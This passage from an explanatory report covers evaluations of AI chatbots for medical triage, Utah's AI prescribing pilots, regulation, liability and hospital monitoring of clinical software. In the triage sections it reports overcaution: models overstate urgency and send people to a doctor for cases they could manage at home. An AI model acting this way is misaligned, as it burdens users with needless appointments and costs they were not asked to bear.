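Combining all six would reduce the figure from a half to about a sixth. That wouldn't be a fair estimate for emergencies in general either, because it also depends on which six someone picked. The pattern is more informative than any average. ChatGPT Health recognized emergencies with obvious signs but did badly when the danger was that the illness would get worse. It identified the asthma patient's rising carbon dioxide, an early sign of failing breathing, but then treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring.

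It also erred toward too much caution, sending people to a doctor in 65% of responses to cases they could have managed at home. When a friend or relative played down the symptoms, its advice on borderline cases changed more often (13.3% of responses against 3.3%), though it nearly always stayed within the range the physicians accepted. More worryingly, its crisis-line banner appeared inconsistently. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, it appeared in all 16 versions of the case without laboratory results and in none of the 16 that added normal results.

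OpenAI answered that the test didn't reflect how people use the product. A spokesperson told Medical Economics that the product is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and NDTV reports that the company also pointed to its continual updates. The first objection is serious, since the prompt told the chatbot to answer even if it would normally ask a question.

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the evaluation format matters by running the original cases through six newer general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, though not through ChatGPT Health itself. The table gives the results for the asthma and ketoacidosis cases.

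| How the model received and answered the case | Rated not urgent enough |
|---|---|
| Original exam-style prompt, answer as a letter | 17% |
| Original wording, answer in sentences | 35% |
| Reworded as a patient might write it, answer in sentences | 50% |
| Reworded as a patient might write it, answer as a letter | 21% |

Letting the models answer in sentences made them look worse, mostly because of how the answers were scored. A typical answer told the patient to get seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if a glucose reading was high or the inhaler stopped working. Two LLMs had to reduce this to one of four letters, each standing for a level of urgency, and they chose the second most urgent. A physician who reviewed a sample thought such advice was safe, and disagreed that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department at once.

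The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health fails in an emergency. But the replication doesn't show that the advice is safe in practice, because no patient read it. Across all the cases, 60% of the free-text answers depended on something the patient still had to check or report. Bean's participants often left out the finding that mattered even when they had the scenario in front of them, and many patients with early ketoacidosis have no way to measure their glucose at night. A test that let the model ask questions and recorded what real people then did would be more informative than another test with multiple-choice answers.

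### Too much care for ordinary complaints

Emergencies are a small share of what people ask about. In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) tested 22 OpenAI models ten times on each of 45 cases that real people had posted online. They chose the cases to match the usual mix. Two were emergencies, 30 needed an appointment and 13 needed no care.

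The best model, o1-mini from 2024, was right 74% of the time, and newer models were no better overall. GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning made 217 errors in 450 answers, and 216 of them overstated the urgency. No model identified more than 48% of the cases that needed no care. Nearly all of the models identified both emergencies every time, but two cases are too few to show that they do so reliably.

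Symptom checkers have long had the same tendency to send people to a doctor unnecessarily. If 13 in 45 users need no care and a chatbot sends all 13 to a doctor, it creates 289 unnecessary appointments for every 1,000 users. A developer who fears lawsuits over missed emergencies has little reason to reduce that number, since other people pay for the appointments.

### Patients who already have a diagnosis in mind

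In *What's Up, Doc?*, Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 real conversations with chatbots about health and found that users often leave out context and ask leading questions, which invite the chatbot to agree. One of Bean's participants asked a leading question of this kind, "Could this be related to stress?"

A leading question narrows the differential to the single condition it names, much as a closed list limits the possible answers. The name also becomes part of the text from which an LLM predicts its answer, which makes sentences about that condition more likely. Training that rewards answers people like can strengthen this effect. Someone who already believes a diagnosis also tends to report the findings that fit it.

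Even a perfect calculation would give a misleading answer if the patient left out an important symptom. For example, a patient who is sure that last night's leftovers gave her food poisoning might mention the meal but not that the pain has moved to the lower right of her abdomen.

| Condition | Base rate | Ate leftovers | Pain moved to lower right | Probability from the meal alone | Probability from both findings |
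|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gastroenteritis | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 96% | 30% |
| Appendicitis | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 3% | 64% |
| Ectopic pregnancy | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1% | 5% |

With the meal alone, Bayes' theorem supports her theory almost completely. One question about whether the pain had moved would have put appendicitis first.

*Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026) measured how much a patient's fixed belief can mislead an LLM. GPT-4o mini played the patient in 1,273 exam cases. In one version it described the case fully. In the other it adopted a plausible wrong answer, stressed whatever supported it and played down the rest, without omitting the contrary facts. After three rounds of conversation, the LLM under test chose one of four answers.

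| Model | Neutral patient | Patient with a wrong belief | Share of errors that matched the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% | more than a third |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% | 47% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.5% | 47.5% | more than a third |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 48.5% | more than a third |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% | 81% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% | 35.5% | more than a third |

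If the models' errors were spread randomly across the three wrong options, a third would match the patient's belief. GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than guessing once the patient had a theory. Telling the models to watch for bias helped some and hurt others, while telling them to consider all relevant medical aspects helped all six, by 2.5 to 5.5 points.

These models are old, and the stronger ones lost the least. The reasoning model o1-mini fell only from 87.2% to 85.1%. But it scored between 64% and 76% when it had to judge a conversation that another LLM had conducted with a biased patient, so reasoning at the end evidently can't make up for a poor interview. The simulated patients were also more stubborn than most real ones and quoted medical terms that few patients would know, so the losses are better read as results under unusually hard conditions than as a forecast for real patients.

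Current models may be able to detect when a patient is describing symptoms unreliably. In *BayesBench* (2026), simulated patients reported symptoms accurately, exaggerated them, played them down or insisted on their own diagnosis. By the middle of the conversation, the strongest models assigned a probability of about 80% to the correct description of the patient, while the smallest stayed close to chance. A chatbot could use this to ask about what a patient has probably left out.

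### Compared with a web search or no care

Many people who turn to a chatbot couldn't easily see a physician instead. Roughly 70% of health conversations with ChatGPT take place outside clinic hours, according to OpenAI figures in Digital Health Insights, and more than 580,000 messages a week come from places over 30 minutes from a hospital. Girish Nadkarni, senior author of the ChatGPT Health study, told Healthcare Brew (2026) that "the need for these tools is real" where care is hard to get.

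In Bean's experiment, people who mostly searched the web were better at naming conditions than those with an LLM and chose the level of care equally well, although web search should in principle be the weaker tool. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* describes online health information as fragmented and hard to judge, with search results that can put rare and frightening diseases at the top. But the people who searched the web in Bean's experiment had a trustworthy national health website to turn to, which many countries lack.

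Chatbots look better when researchers compare them with people who have no help. Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel (2025), in *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, reviewed 19 studies and found triage accuracy of 58% to 76% for LLMs and 47% to 62% for people on their own. The LLM figures apply in practice only if the patient describes the symptoms clearly and follows the model's advice, and we can't safely assume either.

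Whether a given error rate does harm depends on what people would have done without the chatbot. Suppose 40 people have an emergency. On their own judgement, 24 would go to hospital and 16 would stay at home, but each follows the chatbot half the time when it contradicts them. If the chatbot recognizes 90% of emergencies, about seven of the 16 now go and about one of the 24 stays at home, so about six more people go to hospital overall. If it recognizes only half, four of the 16 go and six of the 24 stay at home, so two fewer people go than would have without it. Even the worse chatbot helps people who would never have gone, provided they can reach and afford a hospital.

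Researchers know little about which of these cases is typical because, as *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* points out, their evidence rests mostly on what people say they would do. In one of the few experiments with real patients, *Directional AI Advice* (2026), patients given access to a chatbot were less satisfied with their care, found it harder to communicate with their physicians and expressed less intention to follow medical advice. As a result, some could avoid needless treatment, while others could miss treatment they need. All of them had a physician, so the result is weak evidence about people who have none. A trial for those people would have to recruit them where care is scarce, record what they planned to do before they opened the chatbot, and find out a few weeks later where they went for care and how they were.

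## Deciding what the machine may do alone, and checking it in use

People who follow a chatbot's advice at home are using it without a clinician, whether or not its developer intended that. Hospitals and regulators deliberately decide which tasks a program may do alone, and they must later check whether they decided well.

### Four levels of independence

| Level | What the program does | Who decides | Example |
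|---|---|---|---|
| Reference tool | Answers when a clinician asks | The clinician | DXplain |
| Second opinion | Comments on the clinician's work, asked or not | The clinician | AI Consult in Nairobi |
| First draft for sign-off | Writes the diagnosis and plan | The clinician, by approving or rejecting the draft | The first stage of Utah's prescription pilots |
| Independent action | Diagnoses and treats a defined set of conditions, and refers everyone else | The program, within limits that people set | The later stages of Utah's acne pilot |

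The levels of autonomy differ most when the clinician is too busy to think about the case. With a reference tool or a second opinion, her own plan goes ahead. A draft needs her signature, but signing is the quickest way to clear it, and she may not have formed her own view of the case. If she reviews 60 drafts an hour, she has a minute for each, which is enough time to notice a wrong dose but not to question the patient. A hospital can measure how well she checks drafts by inserting some with known errors and counting how many she corrects, while the software keeps those drafts from reaching patients.

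### The case for more independence

Supporters first argue that AI could help people who get no care at all. Luis Wenus runs Nolla Health, the company behind the acne pilot. In ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), he says that AI will matter most when it "helps people get care they otherwise would not receive". According to the article, about one in three Americans live in a health-care desert.

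The second argument is cost. In a pilot, Utah residents can renew a prescription for $4 through Doctronic, an AI service. State senator Kirk Cullimore, who sponsored the law permitting such pilots, says health care has become too complex and expensive for families (Utah Department of Commerce, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*). *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, also cites provider shortages and calls the pilot a measured step.

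The third argument is that people make a good machine worse by overriding it. In the earlier example, a machine that was right 90% of the time did slightly worse once a physician could overrule it. Elizabeth Nolan Brown writes in Reason that AI might even improve patients' outcomes if the law allowed it to do more.

The access argument is strong where patients would otherwise have no visit. The override argument depends entirely on the 90% figure, which has to be measured on patients like those the program will treat, not on written cases.

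### The case for keeping a clinician

John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that medicine is about "judgment, context, and accountability" as well as arriving at an answer. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs Utah's medical licensing board, says that when he sees patients after six months, their history or situation has often changed, so a drug that suited them before may not suit them now.

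A program can miss such changes because it lacks the data. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) notes that some drugs on Doctronic's list, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, need blood tests to be safe. It quotes a *JAMA Internal Medicine* paper by Jaiswal and colleagues, which found no public evidence that the system can access laboratory results or physicians' notes: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether to require access to patients' records, weighing the benefits against what clinicians ordinarily know when they renew a drug. The comparison is fair because a physician who approves a refill between appointments may not open the record either.

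Toma and Yusupov add two broader objections. The first is that population statistics can't provide the certainty that a decision about one patient demands. But this objection would also rule out decisions by physicians, who don't have certainty either and treat whenever the probability is high enough. The second is that automating easy cases leaves clinicians with only the hard ones and erodes their skill. Results from the colonoscopy studies conflict on whether this erosion occurs.

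The strongest reasons to involve a clinician are limits that better software can't remove. A remote program can't press on a sore abdomen. It may also fail to recognize a condition that isn't on its list, and it will then treat the patient for something else.

### A bladder infection and an exhausted old man

Since yesterday, a healthy woman of 30 has felt burning when she urinates and has kept needing the toilet. In *Does This Woman Have an Acute Uncomplicated Urinary Tract Infection?*, Bent, Nallamothu and colleagues (2002) put the probability of infection at about 50% in women who see a clinician with any urinary symptom. Burning and frequency without vaginal discharge or irritation raise it above 90%. England's Pharmacy First scheme already lets pharmacists treat women aged 16 to 64 for uncomplicated urinary infections without a doctor.

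An 82-year-old man with heart failure, diabetes and kidney disease has felt exhausted for a month. His case and the other patient's differ greatly in how well they meet the five criteria that make diagnosis suitable for a machine.

| Condition | Woman of 30, burning urine | Man of 82, new fatigue |
|---|---|---|
| The true condition is on the list | Nearly always, because the list is short | Dozens of candidates, including his own drugs, and perhaps several at once |
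| Someone can obtain the findings | She can report most of them herself | He needs an examination, blood tests and a review of his records |
| The frequencies fit the patient | Fairly well, among healthy women of her age | Poorly, because few people share his mix of diseases and drugs |
| Somebody can check the answer | A urine culture takes a few days | Sometimes a blood test settles it, but often no single cause explains everything |
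| Someone catches an error in time | Usually, if she gets help when she is no better after two days | A cancer or a failing heart can get worse for weeks while everyone blames his age |

The woman's case is also better suited to a program acting alone because the stakes are lower. A short course of antibiotics rarely does serious harm to one patient, so the treatment threshold is low, although needless courses encourage resistant bacteria. For the man, a program would be more useful as a second opinion that prompts his doctor to check his thyroid and the drugs he takes.

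Even the bladder program would need firm exclusions. It should pass the patient to a clinician if she has any of these:

- *Signs of a kidney infection:* fever, shivering, vomiting, or pain in the side or back.
- *Signs of another illness:* vaginal discharge, a late period, or marked pain low in the abdomen.
- *Higher risks:* pregnancy, diabetes, kidney disease, weak immunity or a catheter. Men and children also need a clinician.
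- *Signs of a resistant infection:* repeated infections, or symptoms that returned after antibiotics.

Suppose 1,000 women use the program and 30 have a dangerous condition, usually a kidney infection. The exclusion questions catch 27 of the 30 and also turn away 243 of the other 970. The program treats the remaining 730, of whom three (0.4%) needed a clinician.

If a third of those 27 women fail to report the symptom that matters, the program treats 739 women, 12 of whom (1.6%) need a clinician. Many participants in Bean's experiment left out such details, so the program should ask about every exclusion directly. Its developers should also test the questions on real patients, because the increase from 0.4% to 1.6% would not appear in a test on complete written cases.

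### Utah's pilots

Utah has the most advanced American experiments in letting AI act alone. Doctronic's AI can renew existing prescriptions for about 190 drugs. The company's physicians check the first 250 requests in each group of drugs before the prescription goes out and the next 1,000 afterwards. From then on, physicians review a random sample of about 10%, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

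Between January and September 2026, patients made 2,317 renewal requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600. The low completion rate may reflect sensible caution, but about three quarters of requests did not produce the quick, automatic renewal that supporters promise. Doctronic reports 97% agreement with physicians and no adverse events. Reviewers flagged 13 renewals over safety concerns, and both physicians disagreed with the AI each time.

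Nolla's pilot goes further because its AI makes the diagnosis. An adult with mild to moderate acne scans her face with an app and fills in a medical history. The AI scores the severity and chooses from eight approved skin treatments, according to TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026). The AI has to block or refer minors, people with severe acne, and anyone who is pregnant or breastfeeding.

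Acne is a good first condition for the machine to handle alone. The evidence is visible, and Nolla says the treatments do nothing worse than irritate or dry the skin. The main diagnostic risk is mistaking a similar-looking condition such as rosacea for acne, which would usually leave the patient using an ineffective cream for some weeks.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes three stages of supervision for pilots of this kind:

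1. Two independent physicians approve every prescription before it reaches a pharmacy.
2. Once the AI has agreed with physicians at least 95% of the time and missed no exclusions "across hundreds of cases", the company can apply to move to weekly reviews after the fact.
3. Physicians audit at least 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every reported adverse event or clinical disagreement.

It is right to review all of the program's decisions at first and let it act alone only after it passes a test, but 95% agreement with physicians is a weak test. If physicians would approve 97% of routine requests, a program that approved everything would agree with them 97% of the time and catch none of the unsafe requests.

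The rule about exclusions is more useful, but testing it takes many patients. If one patient in ten has a reason for exclusion, 500 patients provide only 50 tests of the rule. Even if the app catches all 50, its true miss rate could still be about 6%. The state could get a better answer sooner by sending the app several hundred simulated patients who should all be turned away.

### The rules in late 2026

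In the US, much depends on whether the software is a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. Congress exempted some decision support from the definition in 2016, as the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. The agency revised its guidance on January 6, 2026, and Covington (2026), a law firm, concludes that the revision keeps many existing policies. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and a summary by the CITI Program set out the four criteria. To be exempt, software must:

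1. not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic devices;
2. work with medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline;
3. support a clinician's decision without driving it;
4. show the basis for its advice, so that the clinician can review it independently.

A list of possible diagnoses for a physician can therefore be exempt, while software that detects stroke or sepsis from real-time data is a device, according to the blog Docnotes (2026). Software that advises patients is generally a device too. A program that treats patients on its own can't meet the third criterion, because no clinician makes the decision.

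The fourth criterion is hard to apply to LLMs, because the reasons they write may not be the real basis for their advice. An exemption that relies on the clinician's review assumes that such explanations give more protection than they gave the radiologists in Spitzer's experiment.

Utah's pilots have an uncertain status under federal law. State and federal laws technically don't allow AI to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived its own requirements and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state cannot waive federal law, and that it is unclear whether Nolla's system is a device that needs FDA permission. Doctronic's executives wouldn't say whether they had sought permission, according to The Philadelphia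 Inquirer (2026). Utah's office says its agreements apply only to state rules, so the FDA could change its mind and stop a pilot that the state has approved.

Utah's own medical board wants the Doctronic pilot halted, according to *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026). In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, Bressman (2026) calls the state's approach a flawed regulatory playbook. Nevada and Illinois have moved the opposite way and prohibit AI from providing therapy, though their laws don't cover the diagnosis of physical illness.

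The European Union has postponed the main rules in its AI Act, which impose extra duties on high-risk systems, including risk management and human oversight. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 delays these duties to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to the *National Law Review*'s *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The later date applies to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices. The EU's existing medical device rules continue to apply in the meantime.

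### Who answers for a wrong diagnosis

The law is clearest when a clinician makes the decision. A physician who adopts a program's wrong diagnosis is responsible for it, and the patient can sue for malpractice if a competent physician would have avoided the mistake. Courts have had few chances to rule on cases in which a physician harms a patient by rejecting a program's correct advice.

Utah tries to preserve this arrangement when the AI acts alone. Every prescription is issued under a physician's licence, the company must carry insurance or insure itself, and patients keep their right to sue. Nolla's contract with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), also bars the company from using its terms of service to limit its liability for physical or medical harm.

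But the physician whose name is on the prescription may never have heard of the patient. Nobody has established whether approving the AI's protocol makes that physician negligent when the AI errs. Jaiswal and colleagues list five parties who share the responsibility: the developer, the state agency, the pharmacy, the patient who agreed to the terms, and a contracted physician who checked previous requests.

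They also report that Doctronic's terms deny any physician–patient relationship, cap damages and require individual arbitration. Those terms are hard to reconcile with the state's assurance that companies may not broadly disclaim liability. A court might refuse to enforce them, but an injured patient would have to persuade it first. Licensing authorities also have less power, because the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to its contract, according to the abstract of the *JAMA Health Forum* commentary *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).

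Making the company that sells an independent program liable for its errors would be simpler, since only the company can correct them. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive moves partly in this direction by treating software as a product, and it covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. A patient will still have to show that the software was defective, and a wrong diagnosis alone may not prove that.

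### How Epic's sepsis model fell short

Regulators and hospitals often have to rely on a developer's own figures, which may not match how well a system performs in use. Epic Systems, an American maker of hospital record software, built a model that repeatedly scores inpatients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported that the model scored between 76 and 83 at separating patients with sepsis from the rest, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reported a score of 63 at the University of Michigan's hospital.

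The study covered 38,455 hospital stays, and patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them. The model flagged 6,971 stays, but only 843 of these involved sepsis. It therefore missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and about seven in eight of its alerts were false. Clinicians had been late with antibiotics in only 183 of the 843 cases it caught, so its alerts added little in most of the others.

Epic objected that the study had left out the tuning hospitals should do before using the model. Moving the alert threshold would not have changed the score of 63, which is calculated across all thresholds. Retraining the model on local patients might have changed it, and Epic began recommending that in 2022.

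A later study at the same hospital, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), found that the model did no better than chance when judged only on predictions made before clinicians had acted on a suspicion of sepsis. Much of its apparent accuracy evidently came from the clinicians' orders for tests and drugs. A program that looks accurate while physicians work alongside it can therefore lose that accuracy when it acts alone.

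### Monitoring and switching off

A hospital can detect such failures if it collects the right data from the first day:

- *Final diagnoses.* Staff should phone a random sample of patients after two weeks and check any later test results. Waiting for complaints would miss everyone who went to another hospital.
- *Missed dangerous conditions.* Someone should search admission and death records for all patients, including those the program reassured. These cases are too rare for a small sample.
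- *Override rates.* If clinicians reject 30% of the advice, either the program is poor or they distrust it, and if they reject none, they may have stopped reading. The rate means little until someone checks who was right.
- *Results by patient group.* The hospital should compare errors by age, sex, ethnicity and language, and pool several months of data. A group of 50 patients will often have no missed dangerous condition even if its risk is three times the average.
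- *Changes to the model.* An update can raise accuracy from 90% to 92% on 1,000 test cases by correcting 60 answers and spoiling 40. Before installing it, staff should read the 40, in case one is an ectopic pregnancy that the old version caught.

Someone outside the company should also check the machine in use. Utah's office says it verifies companies' key figures, but its review of Doctronic's renewals was still under way in the autumn, with ten volunteer clinicians and no official auditor.

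The hospital should also decide in advance what will make it switch the program off, because a manager who has just paid for it will be inclined to delay. Utah requires companies in its pilots for new treatments to report a severe adverse event within 24 hours. After a report, the program stops acting independently and physicians go back to reviewing every case.

A slower decline needs a rule based on counts. Suppose the hospital accepts four missed dangerous conditions per 1,000 women whom the bladder program treats, and pauses the program if a batch of 1,000 reaches nine. If the program hasn't changed, chance alone will trigger a pause in about 2% of batches. The rule will trigger a pause about 85% of the time if the true rate has tripled, but only about 41% of the time if it has doubled. The hospital should therefore also keep a running total over several batches.

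A hospital can switch the program off only if clinicians can take over its work. If the program treats 730 women a week and each would need ten minutes with a clinician, the hospital needs about 120 hours of clinicians' time a week, or three full-time posts. A hospital that cut those posts when it bought the program will be under pressure to leave it running.
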